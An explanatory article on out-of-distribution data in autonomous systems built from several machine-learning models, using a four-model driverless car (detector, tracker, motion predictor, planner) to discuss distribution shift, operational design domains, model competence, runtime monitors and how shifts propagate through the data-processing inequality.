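# Out-of-distribution data in autonomous systems built from several machine-learning models

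## What is a system of learned models, and what is out-of-distribution data?

An autonomous system is a machine that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a household robot. Many of these machines run several machine-learning models at once. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect images on which people have marked the pedestrians, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs unlike the examples in a model's training data. For example, a photograph of a snow-covered road is OOD for a model trained only on images from dry summer days. Models tend to make more errors on OOD inputs, and in a machine with several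 models, one model's errors can cause errors in others that use its output as input.

A component model is one of the learned models in the system, with its own inputs, outputs and training data. An interface is where one component model's output becomes another's input, and it includes the format, timing and meaning of the data passed between them. A model is upstream of the models that use its output, and those models are downstream of it.

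### Sense, Understand, Decide, Act

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide the work of an autonomous system into four stages: Sense, Understand, Decide and Act. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, illustrate the first two with a barometer. In the Sense stage, the barometer measures air pressure. In the Understand stage, software calculates altitude from the pressure, correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The measured and calculated properties together make up the world model, the system's continually updated description of its surroundings. The Decide stage uses this description to choose a course of action, and the Act stage carries it out.

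The stages run in a closed loop, meaning that the system's actions partly determine the data its models receive later. When a car brakes, for example, its next camera image comes from a different spot than it would have if the car had kept its speed.

The Understand and Decide stages can both use learned models, alone or alongside conventional software. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a delivery drone that has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control with a household robot arm that uses an end-to-end model, a single network that maps observations directly to actions.

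### A car with four learned models

A simplified car with four component models in sequence illustrates the modular design. Manufacturers divide the work in various ways, and some track objects with conventional software, but the order of the steps below is common.

| Component model | What goes in | What comes out | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Camera images, one at a time | For each object, a box, a class such as "cyclist" and a confidence score | Road images on which people drew the boxes and chose the classes |
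| Tracker | The detector's boxes from successive images, with their times | One track per object, with an identity number, position, heading and speed | Sequences of boxes, with human labels for which boxes belong to the same object |
| Motion predictor | Recent tracks and a road map | Several possible paths for each road user over the next few seconds, each with a probability | Hand-corrected tracks from recorded drives, split into a past (the input) and a future (the right answer) |
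| Planner | The predicted paths, the map and the route | A path and speed for the car itself | Recordings of human drivers and the traffic around them |

Suppose a cyclist approaches a junction. The detector outputs a box around the cyclist in each image. A single box doesn't show the cyclist's speed or past positions, so the tracker links the boxes from successive images and outputs, say, object 14, a cyclist moving at five metres per second. From that track and the map, the predictor computes a 70% probability that the cyclist will ride straight on and a 30% probability that he will turn across the car's path. The planner outputs a path that slows the car, and conventional controllers convert the path into steering and braking. Hodge and colleagues' scheme puts the detector and tracker in Understand and the predictor and planner in Decide, which includes forecasting possible futures.

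Only the detector receives an image. The other three models work on numbers computed by other models, plus a map and a route.

### Training distribution and distribution shift

The standard definitions start from one model. Engineers train a model *f* on a finite set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the correct output. For the detector, x is an image and y is the set of boxes and classes that an annotator put on it. Statistical theory treats these pairs as independent draws from a probability distribution, P_train, with density p_train(x, y). This training distribution is unknown, and engineers have only the sample. In use, the inputs and their correct outputs follow some distribution P_test, and a distribution shift is a difference between P_train and P_test. Standard machine-learning methods assume that the two are the same, which Sinha and colleagues say is often unrealistic.

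The joint density p(x, y) factors as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y). Each of the usual named shifts changes one factor and holds the other fixed.

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The common example is a detector with daytime training images that has to work at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, so the right answer for any given image has not changed, but the images have. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) gives the first snow of the season, after a summer-only data set, as another case.
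- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues take a pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians. Each pedestrian looks as before; there are simply more of them.
- Concept shift: p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes. Suppose a town reverses the priority rule at a junction. Cars approach it along the same tracks and at the same speeds as before, but the ones that used to drive on now stop, and the motion predictor's learned link between approach and outcome is wrong.

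Label shift can make a well-calibrated detector's confidence scores wrong. Suppose a vague shape at the roadside is three times as likely to appear when the object is a pedestrian as when it is a post. If one in ten such objects in the training data was a pedestrian, the probability that the shape is a pedestrian is 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9), or 25%. In a country where three in ten are pedestrians, the probability is 0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7), or about 56%, but a detector calibrated on the training data still outputs 25%.

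Researchers use these names differently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with an entirely new class, an extreme case of the formula in which the probability of the class rises from zero. If the detector's list of classes contains no animals, it cannot classify a deer on the road correctly, even if its probabilities are adjusted. Other researchers call the appearance of a new class novelty and treat it separately. Sinha and colleagues use "concept shift" for any fundamental change, including a slow one, in the process that generates the data. Their example is a drone whose motors wear out until a learned model of its flight becomes dangerously inaccurate.

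Out-of-distribution data also has causes other than weather and geography. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and training sets that lack dangerous situations because nobody could safely record them. They also mention a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. Another of their examples is a fault at an interface, with no change in the outside world, where one software module calculates the temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit.

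The period over which one compares the distributions also matters. Engineers usually shuffle together training images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a single trip mostly has one kind. Sinha and colleagues point out that the inputs from one trip therefore differ in distribution from the training data even in ordinary conditions, and that these inputs are correlated with each other, so a detector that misses an object in one image is more likely to miss it in the next.

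### When is a single input out of distribution?

Distribution shift is a difference between two populations of data. People usually apply "out of distribution" to a single image or track, which makes the term harder to define. Sinha and colleagues state that it has no generally accepted precise definition.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate the difficulty of deciding which data count as OOD. They tested a standard image-classification network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, and brightened the test photographs step by step. The network correctly labelled 93.7% of the unaltered photographs, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. The photographs at factor four look clearly different from the training set. Whether those at factor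 two count as OOD depends on where one chooses to draw the line, which the data do not determine.

A geometric test for in-distribution data does not work for images. The test counts an input as in distribution if it lies between training examples, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never meet this condition, even ordinary test photographs from the same collection as the training images, so the test would exclude almost everything except the training examples themselves.

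Guérin and colleagues mention a precise definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a threshold chosen in advance. This makes OOD a property of a set of images and one particular model, so the definition can't be used to classify the single image a car's camera has just captured. It is more practical to treat OOD as a matter of degree, meaning how much an input differs from the training distribution of a named model. Anyone who builds an OOD detector (a method that flags OOD inputs) then has to pick a cut-off.

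### The specified conditions, the training data and the model's competence

An input can fall outside the conditions the manufacturer specified for the machine, it can differ from the training data, and the model can handle it badly. These are separate facts, and much confusion in the subject comes from treating them as one.

Hodge and colleagues draw these sets of data as nested regions. W is all the data that the system could encounter. C, a part of W, is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the whole system is meant to operate, for instance motorways in daylight with at most moderate rain. M is the part of C that the trained model covers. It is smaller than C because no one can collect data on everything that a specification allows. B is the part of M where the model still goes wrong because of its structure or its training. For a car with full automation everywhere,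 level 5 on the usual scale, C would equal W.

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C because the specification doesn't cover it. A rare European sign lies inside C, but they place it outside M because so few training images contain it that the model may not learn it. A sign within M can still cause errors. In the example, the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, but the resulting model had failed to learn one particular sign, which is therefore in B.

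The distinction matters because each gap needs a different fix. For the Chinese sign, the manufacturer can keep the car out of China or widen the specification and start again. For the rare sign, the engineers need to collect more images. More images may not help with the sign in B, and the engineers may have to change the model or its training.

I

n one respect their wording is confusing. Hodge and colleagues describe region B as OOD with respect to M, although B lies inside M. It is clearer to say that inputs in B are in distribution for the model but outside its region of competence, the set of inputs on which it performs well enough for its task. The rare sign is a borderline case as well, since a few images of it do exist in the training data. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may fail on rare inputs even with no distribution shift at all, simply because a finite sample contains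 too few of them.

The map also simplifies how the regions relate. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw the training distribution inside the ODD, as Hodge and colleagues do, but add that in theory neither has to contain the other. For example, a car whose ODD covers only motorways may have a detector trained on thousands of city streets. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside because engineers generally collect training data to represent an ODD they have already written, as safety authorities recommend. They also note that engineers can define an ODD for the whole system in terms of position, speed and weather, or for one model in terms of image brightness and contrast, and that the two boundaries do not always match.

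One way to define a model's competence is by its scope, which Guérin and colleagues define as the set of inputs x for which *f*(x) = Ω(x), where *f* is the model and Ω(x) is the correct answer. This works for a model that names signs, but less well for a planner, because many different paths through a junction are acceptable. Sinha and colleagues observe that judging competence requires a measure of performance, which engineers can tailor to the task, for example by measuring how well a drone lands.

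### Why unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

In the brightness experiment, the network's region of competence extended beyond the training distribution in some places and fell short of it in others. At factor four, where the photographs look nothing like the training set, the network still labelled more than a third of them correctly. It mislabelled 6.3% of the unaltered photographs, which researchers conventionally count as in distribution. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training examples often include inputs that the finished model misclassifies.

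Some unfamiliar features don't matter to the task. Hodge and colleagues repeat an example from McAllister and colleagues (2019) of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its camera images are OOD and many neural networks would give highly uncertain outputs, even though ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

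Errors on familiar-looking inputs are more worrying because the input shows no sign of a problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes one way they can arise in a model that helps an aircraft land. An image may look valid and the model may give a confident output even though the internal features its estimate normally depends on are missing.

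Test results support claims about the kind of data used in the tests, so a system operating outside its training distribution lacks that evidence. The same is true outside its operational design domain (ODD). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety case pattern with one claim for operation inside the defined operating context and a separate claim that the system remains sufficiently safe outside it. Leaving the ODD does not necessarily lead to harm, but the safety argument has to cover it.

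### One model's definitions, four models in the car

A wrong output also does not always cause an accident. The delivery drone may crash if its detector misses a nearby tree, but probably nothing happens if the detector misses an unfamiliar bird far away. Sinha and colleagues use these examples to argue that the consequences of OOD data depend on the rest of the system and its state at that moment. A definition that mentions only *f* and its inputs cannot distinguish between the two cases.

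P_train, M and B each belong to a single model, so the car has four training distributions and four regions of competence, but one ODD. When the cyclist reaches the junction at dusk, we have to ask separately for each model whether its input is out of distribution. The image may be unlike the detector's training images while the track is ordinary for the predictor, or the other way round. Yet Hodge and colleagues found in their review that most research on OOD data examines the effect on one component and does not follow it through the system. The ODD does not address this either, because it specifies roads, weather and speed, and sets no limits on the numbers that the tracker passes to the predictor.

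## How can the same situation be unfamiliar to one model and familiar to another?

Whether a scene is out of distribution depends on the model, because the models in one machine rarely receive the same input.

When a cyclist approaches a junction at dusk, the detector receives camera images of the scene over a few seconds. The motion predictor receives tracks, which depend on the camera, the detector, the tracker and the map. To check whether the scene is unfamiliar to the detector, an engineer compares the images with the detector's training images. To check whether it is unfamiliar to the predictor, the engineer compares the tracks with the predictor's training tracks. Because these comparisons use different data, the scene may be unfamiliar to one model and familiar to the other, so a description of it as out of distribution is incomplete unless it includes which model is meant.

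Much of this is already in the literature, though mostly for one model at a time. Hodge and colleagues describe data that are inside the ODD but OOD "w.r.t. M", where M is one trained model. Sinha and colleagues come closest to the case of several models, with two examples about a delivery drone. The drone's vision model meets a covariate shift at night. Its interaction models, which forecast how other agents will behave around it, meet a shift when the drone flies aggressively but their training data came from slow, cautious flights. Sinha and colleagues use these examples for other purposes, but together they show that a cautious flight at night can be unfamiliar to the vision model and familiar to the interaction models, while an aggressive flight at noon can be the reverse.

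Guérin and colleagues note that, under the usual definition, whether an input is OOD depends on the task and the training data, not on the network. If engineers train two detectors on the same images, a picture that is OOD for one is OOD for the other, even if only one of them labels it correctly.

### Where the differences come from

The most obvious reason is that the models receive different inputs. A track records an object's position, heading, speed and class, so two scenes that differ only in light, colour or weather produce the same track, provided the detector works in both. A track can also reveal something that no single image shows. For example, a car reversing down a motorway slip road looks ordinary in each image, but its movement across them is unusual.

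The models' training sets also differ. A manufacturer might train the detector on images from ten countries and the predictor on tracks from two cities. A roundabout in a third city would then be familiar to the detector but possibly new to the predictor.

Even in the same surroundings, whether a situation is familiar to a model depends partly on the model's task. Hodge and colleagues compare a cleaning robot with a medical delivery robot in the same hospital. The robots share an operational domain but encounter different distributions of data. Models inside one robot can differ in this way too. A model that reads door signs and one that finds spills on the floor may share a camera but rely on parts of the image that have little in common.

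A model can also learn to disregard a feature. For instance, a model is invariant to brightness if its output stays the same when the brightness changes. Engineers encourage this with data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images, some darker, some tilted or recoloured. Augmentation widens the training distribution, so a dark image may no longer be OOD, and it also trains the network to give the same output for the dark copy and the original. Two models can therefore differ in how well they handle the same camera image if their engineers augmented the training data differently. An OOD detector may also score the image differently for each model. Sinha and colleagues note that such detectors often measure distance between a model's learned features instead of between pixels, and each model has its own features.

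### Four combinations of detector and predictor

With two models, there are four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar input. The table splits one of them into two cases because it can be either harmless or dangerous.

| Detector's image | Predictor's track | Example | Predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | A cyclist on an ordinary street in daylight | Usually sound |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | A car at night, which the detector boxes correctly | Usually sound |
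| Unfamiliar | Familiar | An unknown vehicle, which the detector labels "car" | Possibly wrong, with nothing odd in the track |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | A pedestrian walking along a motorway | Unreliable |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | An overturned lorry across two lanes | Unreliable |

On the ordinary street, both models receive the kind of data their engineers tested them on, so the test results give a fair idea of how often they will make errors there.

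Suppose the detector was trained only on daytime images and the car drives at night. Nearly every pixel differs from the training images, so the detector's input is unfamiliar. If the detector still puts the right box around each vehicle and assigns the right class, the tracker produces the same tracks as it would at noon, and the predictor's input is both familiar and accurate. An alarm triggered by unfamiliar images would stop the car on every night drive, with no benefit to the passengers as long as the boxes were right.

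Even a fairly small change in the image can be dangerous if it is unfamiliar to the detector but produces an output that is familiar to the predictor. Suppose the detector's training images contain no street-sweeping machines. The detector has a fixed list of classes, say car, lorry, bus, cyclist and pedestrian, and unless it has some way to decline, it must assign one of them to a sweeper, so it outputs "car". *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) shows a real error of this kind, in which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. The predictor then receives a car moving at two metres per second beside the kerb. Its training data contain thousands of such tracks, most of them from drivers looking for a parking space, so it predicts that the car will park or pull out, but the sweeper creeps along the kerb, stops and backs up.

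No comparison between this track and the predictor's training tracks will reveal the problem, because the position and speed are in their normal ranges and the predictor receives the label "car" all the time. For the predictor, this is a concept shift, as described in the previous section, since inputs that look the same now lead to different outcomes. The detector's confidence score might give a warning if the interface passes it on, but Sinha and colleagues observe that classification networks are often wrong with high confidence on OOD data.

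Sometimes only the predictor's input is unfamiliar, as when a driver leaves a broken-down car and walks along the motorway. The person is upright, in daylight, against grey asphalt, so a detector trained in cities detects them easily. The resulting track shows a pedestrian moving at 1.4 metres per second along a motorway lane. If the predictor learned from city streets, where pedestrians keep to pavements and cross at junctions, it has little basis for a forecast. The drone that flies more aggressively than it did during data collection is another example, though in that case the drone's own flying causes the unfamiliar tracks.

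An overturned lorry can be unfamiliar to both the detector and the predictor. The image shows an underside and a row of wheels in the wrong place, and the track shows a large, motionless object across two lanes while other vehicles squeeze past on the hard shoulder. But the predictor receives that track only if the detector outputs a box for the lorry. If the detector misses it, the predictor receives an empty lane, which is very common in its training data. The tracks of the other vehicles may still be odd, since they swerve around something the detector didn't report. The row of the table that applies therefore depends on both the scene and the detector's output. The sweeper may well be harder to notice than the lorry, because the lorry can leave signs in the inputs of two models and the sweeper in only one.

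### Ordinary inputs in a new combination

In the case of the motorway pedestrian, the predictor's training data may include many pedestrians, many objects moving at walking pace and many motorways, but not all three together. No single input has shifted. The shift is in the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of inputs.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model combines signals from a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. For the patch of road ahead, each signal is either "object" or "nothing". Each is "object" half the time, both in the training data and in use, but the two signals disagree in 1% of cases in the training data and 50% in use.

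| Camera | Lidar | Share of training cases | Share of cases in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | 49.5% | 25% |
| Object | Nothing | 0.5% | 25% |
| Nothing | Object | 0.5% | 25% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 49.5% | 25% |

The camera outputs "object" in 50% of cases both before and after the change, and so does the lidar, so neither sensor's own distribution has changed. The change in their joint distribution can be measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. Each of the four rows differs by 0.245, so the distance is ½ × 4 × 0.245 = 0.49, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. This distance also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here that event is "the sensors disagree", and the difference is 0.50 − 0.01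 = 0.49.

A timing fault could produce such numbers if the lidar data arrived so late that they described a different stretch of road from the camera image. Each signal would keep its usual frequency, but the two would be unrelated. The effect on the combining model is hard to predict. The signals disagreed in only 100 of its 10,000 training cases, so a model that simply copied the camera would have done well in training. In use, they disagree in 5,000 of every 10,000 cases.

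The total variation distance between two joint distributions is always at least as large as the distance between the distributions of any single input. Checks on individual inputs can therefore prove that a shift has happened, but they can't rule one out. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no inputs already have 1,024 combinations, and a real track contains many continuous numbers. Time adds further combinations, since a sequence of labels can be odd even when each label is ordinary. For example, Ryan and McDermid recall that in the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, the automated driving system repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

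The model-by-model definition can miss a problem when one learned model uses only the camera, another uses only the lidar, and conventional software merges their outputs. After the timing fault, each model's input still follows its own training distribution, so neither model is out of distribution. But the machine's engineers may never have tested it in this state. Someone therefore has to check whether the models' inputs are consistent with each other, as well as checking each model separately.

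### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to measure?

Researchers disagree about whether a safety monitor should look for unfamiliar inputs or for wrong outputs. Sinha and colleagues describe the two views and treat them as complementary. The distribution view compares populations of data and suits questions such as how much a model's average error will rise in a new country. The other view, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns one particular model's domain of competence, meaning when and where we can trust its individual predictions.

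Guérin and colleagues argue for judging inputs by the model's competence, meaning whether *f* gets them right. They call the detection of inputs that *f* gets wrong out-of-model-scope detection. They regard OOD detection as a stand-in for it, which researchers adopted because they believed that a network does well on whatever resembles its training data. To test the stand-in, they built 54 scenarios from three image collections, nine kinds of unfamiliar data for each collection and two network designs. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every ordinary one. In 18 of the scenarios, the unfamiliar images belonged to entirely new classes. This is the most favourable case for the detector, because the network cannot be right about any of those images. Even so, in at least half of those 18 scenarios the perfect detector missed more than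 7% of the network's errors. The missed errors were mistakes on ordinary test images.

The accuracies from the brightness experiment in the previous section show both kinds of failure. Suppose a perfect OOD detector receives 10,000 unaltered photographs and 10,000 at brightness factor three, and counts all the brightened ones as OOD. The network mislabels 630 of the unaltered photographs and 4,480 of the brightened ones. The detector stops 4,480 of these 5,110 errors, or 88%, by rejecting every brightened photograph, but it misses the other 630 and discards 5,520 correct answers. In a car, missed errors could cause accidents and discarded correct answers cause needless stops.

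Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, similarly propose to label each test image "accept" if the deployed classifier predicts its class correctly and "reject" otherwise. A robust model should then accept many images with a covariate shift that a weak model should reject. Their proposal addresses a disagreement about such images, for example a drawing of a dog when the training set held photographs. Some researchers wanted detectors to reject all of them, while others wanted detectors to reject only new classes. Averly and Chao point out that the first policy assumes a classifier that fails on every shifted image, and the second assumes one that never fails on them.

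In a machine with several models, the same dusk image can therefore be suitable for one model and unsuitable for another. Averly and Chao's experiments on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, also suggest that one type of monitor won't suit every model. The best method depended on whether the monitor had to detect new classes, misclassified shifted images or misclassified ordinary images, and it could also depend on the classifier. A simple baseline that uses the classifier's highest class probability did well at detecting misclassified images, often better than more advanced methods.

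*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) offers further evidence that OOD detectors treat unfamiliar inputs as ones the classifier will get wrong. It compares seven detection algorithms on images of new classes and on shifted images of known classes. None could reject a large share of the new classes without also rejecting a large share of the shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The competence view also has weaknesses. If "in scope" means that *f*(x) equals the right answer, a lucky guess is in scope. A ten-class classifier that guessed at random would be right one time in ten, and nobody should rely on those answers. Caution is also needed because some covariate shifts make the task itself ill-posed, as *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out. If fog hides the road completely, for example, no classifier can determine whether a pedestrian stands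 in it, so the system should reject the image whatever the model outputs.

It is also unclear what a correct output is for a motion predictor. If it gives the cyclist a 30% probability of turning, his turning does not make the prediction wrong, since such events should happen about three times in ten. Judging the predictor requires comparing its stated probabilities with the outcomes in many similar cases, and deciding which cases are similar again raises the question of which population they come from. Dario and colleagues relax the definition and count an input as in scope if the model is acceptably accurate on it. This helps with a continuous output such as an aircraft's position, but engineers still have to decide what accuracy is acceptable.

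In practice, the two camps differ mainly in how they score a monitor during development. Guérin and colleagues stress that both build their monitors in the same way, from the training data and usually from the network's internal features, because the right answer isn't available at run time. The case for scoring by competence is strong, since a monitor that stops 88% of errors should be credited for that, however well or badly it tells bright photographs from dim ones.

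However, these scores need labelled test data, which cover only the shifts that somebody thought to collect. For other shifts, engineers may have only a measure of unfamiliarity.

### White ceilings and black ceilings

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) describes the robot that learned to avoid collisions under white ceilings and then encountered black ones. The goal was a monitor that responds to an unfamiliar obstacle but ignores an unfamiliar wall colour.

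In one study, a variational autoencoder was trained on images from the training environment. This network compresses an image into a few numbers and redraws the image from them. Given an image of a corridor in another building, it tends to redraw the corridor with the training building's floors and colours but keep the doors and obstacles. A collision predictor then runs on several redrawn versions. If only the ceiling has changed, the predictions are similar across versions. In a simulation with traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, the predictions became uncertain when a cone came into view.

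McAllister and colleagues also tested the method on recordings from a small radio-controlled car, using one building for training and another for testing. The car called for human help whenever a monitor raised an alarm, and the researchers assumed that this help always prevented the crash. The table gives the share of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50% and 90% of the time.

| Basis for calling for help | 50% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
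|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the image alone | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Several collision predictors and their disagreement | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Several collision predictors on redrawn images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

The unfamiliarity score did worse than chance, since a car that called for help at random half the time would avert roughly half of its crashes. Most of the improvement came from predicting collisions, not from redrawing the images, which added about two percentage points at 50% autonomy and took away about one at 90%. The result is also not a clean test of the distribution view, because the score detected unfamiliarity poorly, and its values for the two buildings overlapped considerably.

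Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the model. A second model in the same robot might use ceiling colour to recognise which room the robot is in. The black ceiling would then be a serious novelty for the room recogniser, even though it is harmless for the collision predictor.

### Is the system's ODD the only boundary that matters?

One could object that these boundaries are an internal matter for the manufacturer, which specifies one operational design domain (ODD) for the whole car and has to show that the car is safe within it. If the car fails on a permitted road in permitted weather, it doesn't matter to the victim which model had too little relevant training data. People can also read an ODD, and a car can check parts of it with simple sensors.

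The objection is right about responsibility, but it doesn't help engineers find the failures, because each model can have gaps inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues report that when safety engineers find thinly covered areas, they currently refine the requirements or narrow the ODD. That works for heavy rain, which the car can measure before it sets off, but not for the pedestrian on the motorway, who may appear in fine weather, on a permitted road, when the car is already there.

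In a position paper presented at SAFECOMP 2024, a computer safety conference, Ryan and McDermid go further and argue that a learned component's operating domain is "fundamentally different to ours". People write an ODD in terms of roads, weather and other road users, but the component works on arrays of numbers, and the inputs it handles well may not match any description in the ODD. For example, fog may be hard for a human driver and easy for the model, or the reverse. They think a more detailed ODD and more training data would close some gaps but could also create false confidence.

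Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers probe the trained model to find its actual operating domain, then look for protections elsewhere in the system to cover the gaps. Engineers would retrain only when a gap poses a severe risk and they have no better way to deal with it. The paper contains no experiment, and its authors say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. One difficulty they name is translating the model's internal representation into terms a safety analyst can use.

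*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a paper on aircraft landing, separates three questions: whether an input plausibly belongs to the operating environment, whether the model's outputs look abnormal, and whether its internal representation contains the features that its estimate depends on. The paper uses "out of model scope" to mean that those features are missing, whereas Guérin and colleagues use the term to mean that the model's answer is wrong.

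Ryan and McDermid's translation problem is probably harder for models further down the chain. If the detector has a gap, an engineer can look at the images that fall into it. But a gap in the predictor is a set of tracks, so to describe it as a situation on the road, the engineer has to work out which scenes would make the detector and tracker produce them.

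## How does a shift pass from one model to the next?

In the four-model car, only the detector receives images of the road. A change in light or weather reaches the motion predictor through the tracks that the detector and tracker produce, so one can calculate the predictor's input distribution from the detector's.

Treat the detector and tracker together as one upstream model. Let x be the short run of camera images behind one track, P(x) the probability of those images, and K(y | x) the probability that the upstream model outputs track y when it receives x. The distribution of the predictor's inputs is

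M(y) = Σₓ K(y | x) P(x).

A track's frequency is the frequency of each kind of scene times how often that scene leads to the track, summed over all kinds of scene. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, write the resulting distribution of tracks as K ∘ P, where K is the upstream model and P is the distribution of scenes. If the distribution of scenes changes from P_train to P_test while the upstream model stays the same, the distribution of the predictor's inputs changes from K ∘ P_train to K ∘ P_test.

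### The data-processing inequality

Passing two distributions through the same fixed model cannot increase the divergence between them. This result is the data-processing inequality. In symbols,

D(K ∘ P_test ‖ K ∘ P_train) ≤ D(P_test ‖ P_train),

where D is a divergence, a number that measures how much two distributions differ. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) states the inequality for a whole family of divergences, which includes the total variation distance used in the previous section.

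Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event between two distributions. Any event at the predictor, such as "the track jumps sideways", is also an event at the detector, namely "the upstream model produces a track that jumps sideways from these images", and it has the same probability under either description. Every difference at the predictor is therefore also a difference at the detector, so the largest difference at the detector must be at least as big as the largest at the predictor.

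A change in the scenes thus can't cause a bigger shift at the predictor than at the detector, provided that three conditions hold.

- The upstream model is unchanged. If engineers update the detector after recording the predictor's training tracks, K is different, and the tracks can shift even though the roads haven't.
- The predictor receives nothing except the upstream model's output. Real predictors also receive a road map, and an out-of-date map adds a shift that isn't in the images. One can restore the inequality by counting the images and the map together as the input, but then the bound includes the map's shift as well.
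- The predictor's training tracks came from the upstream model. Manufacturers and researchers often use hand-corrected tracks instead. If R is the distribution of those, the data-processing inequality does not limit the distance between R and K ∘ P_test.

Even when all three hold, the bound can be useless. Suppose the manufacturer fits a new camera and every image it takes is distinguishable from every training image. The total variation distance at the detector is then 1, the maximum, so the inequality places no limit on the distance at the predictor.

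### A calculation for day and night

An example with invented numbers shows how a shift can shrink. Suppose 90% of the training scenes are in daylight, but the car then works mostly in the evening and only 40% of its scenes are. Day or night is the only thing that changes, so the total variation distance at the detector is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The upstream model outputs a clean track in 95% of day scenes and 85% of night scenes. The share of clean tracks is

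- 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 94% in training,
- 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 89% in use.

If tracks differ only in whether they are clean or flawed, the distance at the predictor is 0.94 − 0.89 = 0.05, a tenth of the distance at the detector.

The factor of ten comes from how similarly the upstream model works by day and by night. Polyanskiy and Wu give a general rule, due to Roland Dobrushin, that the distance after a model is at most the distance before it multiplied by a factor. That factor is the largest total variation distance between the model's outputs for any two inputs. Here the two inputs are day and night, so the factor is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. If the detector worked equally well in both, the factor would be zero and the predictor's inputs wouldn't change.

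One should not expect such a large reduction in general. The upstream model looks random in this example only because "night" covers many different images. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same images. If two sets of images lead to two different tracks, Dobrushin's factor for the network is 1, which does not guarantee any reduction.

Sorting tracks into clean and flawed also hides part of the shift. Suppose flawed tracks have gaps by day but jump sideways at night. Between training and use, the share of tracks with gaps falls from 4.5% to 2%, while the share that jump rises from 1.5% to 9%. Counting the two flaws separately raises the distance from 0.05 to ½ × (0.05 + 0.025 + 0.075) = 0.075. More importantly, it shows that jumping tracks have become six times as common.

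### Why a small gap can be serious

Now suppose the manufacturer trained the predictor on hand-labelled tracks, which are always clean. The same two deployments give different distances.

| Predictor's training tracks | Distance in the original mix of scenes | Distance after the change to 40% day |
|---|---|---|
| The upstream model's own output, 94% clean | 0 | 0.05 |
| Hand-labelled, 100% clean | 0.06 | 0.11 |

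In the second row, more than half of the final gap exists before conditions change. That part comes from the interface between the models, because the predictor was trained on one kind of track but receives another. A test with hand-labelled tracks would not reveal it.

A total variation distance of 0.11 can still raise the average error substantially, because it measures only how much probability has moved, and the model's errors may be concentrated in that part. The predictor has never received a flawed track, so nothing in its training determined what it should output for one. Suppose its forecasts are off by 1 metre on clean tracks and by 10 metres on flawed ones. The average error in use is 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 10, or about 2 metres. If the manufacturer had included flawed tracks in the training set and the error on them were 2 metres, the average would be about 1.1 metres on the same inputs.

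The Kullback–Leibler divergence, by contrast, is infinite in this case. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and flawed tracks have probability 0.11 in use and zero in training. The infinite value reflects a practical limit of importance reweighting, which Sinha and colleagues describe as the simplest correction for covariate shift. Engineers using it give more weight to the training examples that are common in use, but they cannot do this for flawed tracks if the training set contains none.

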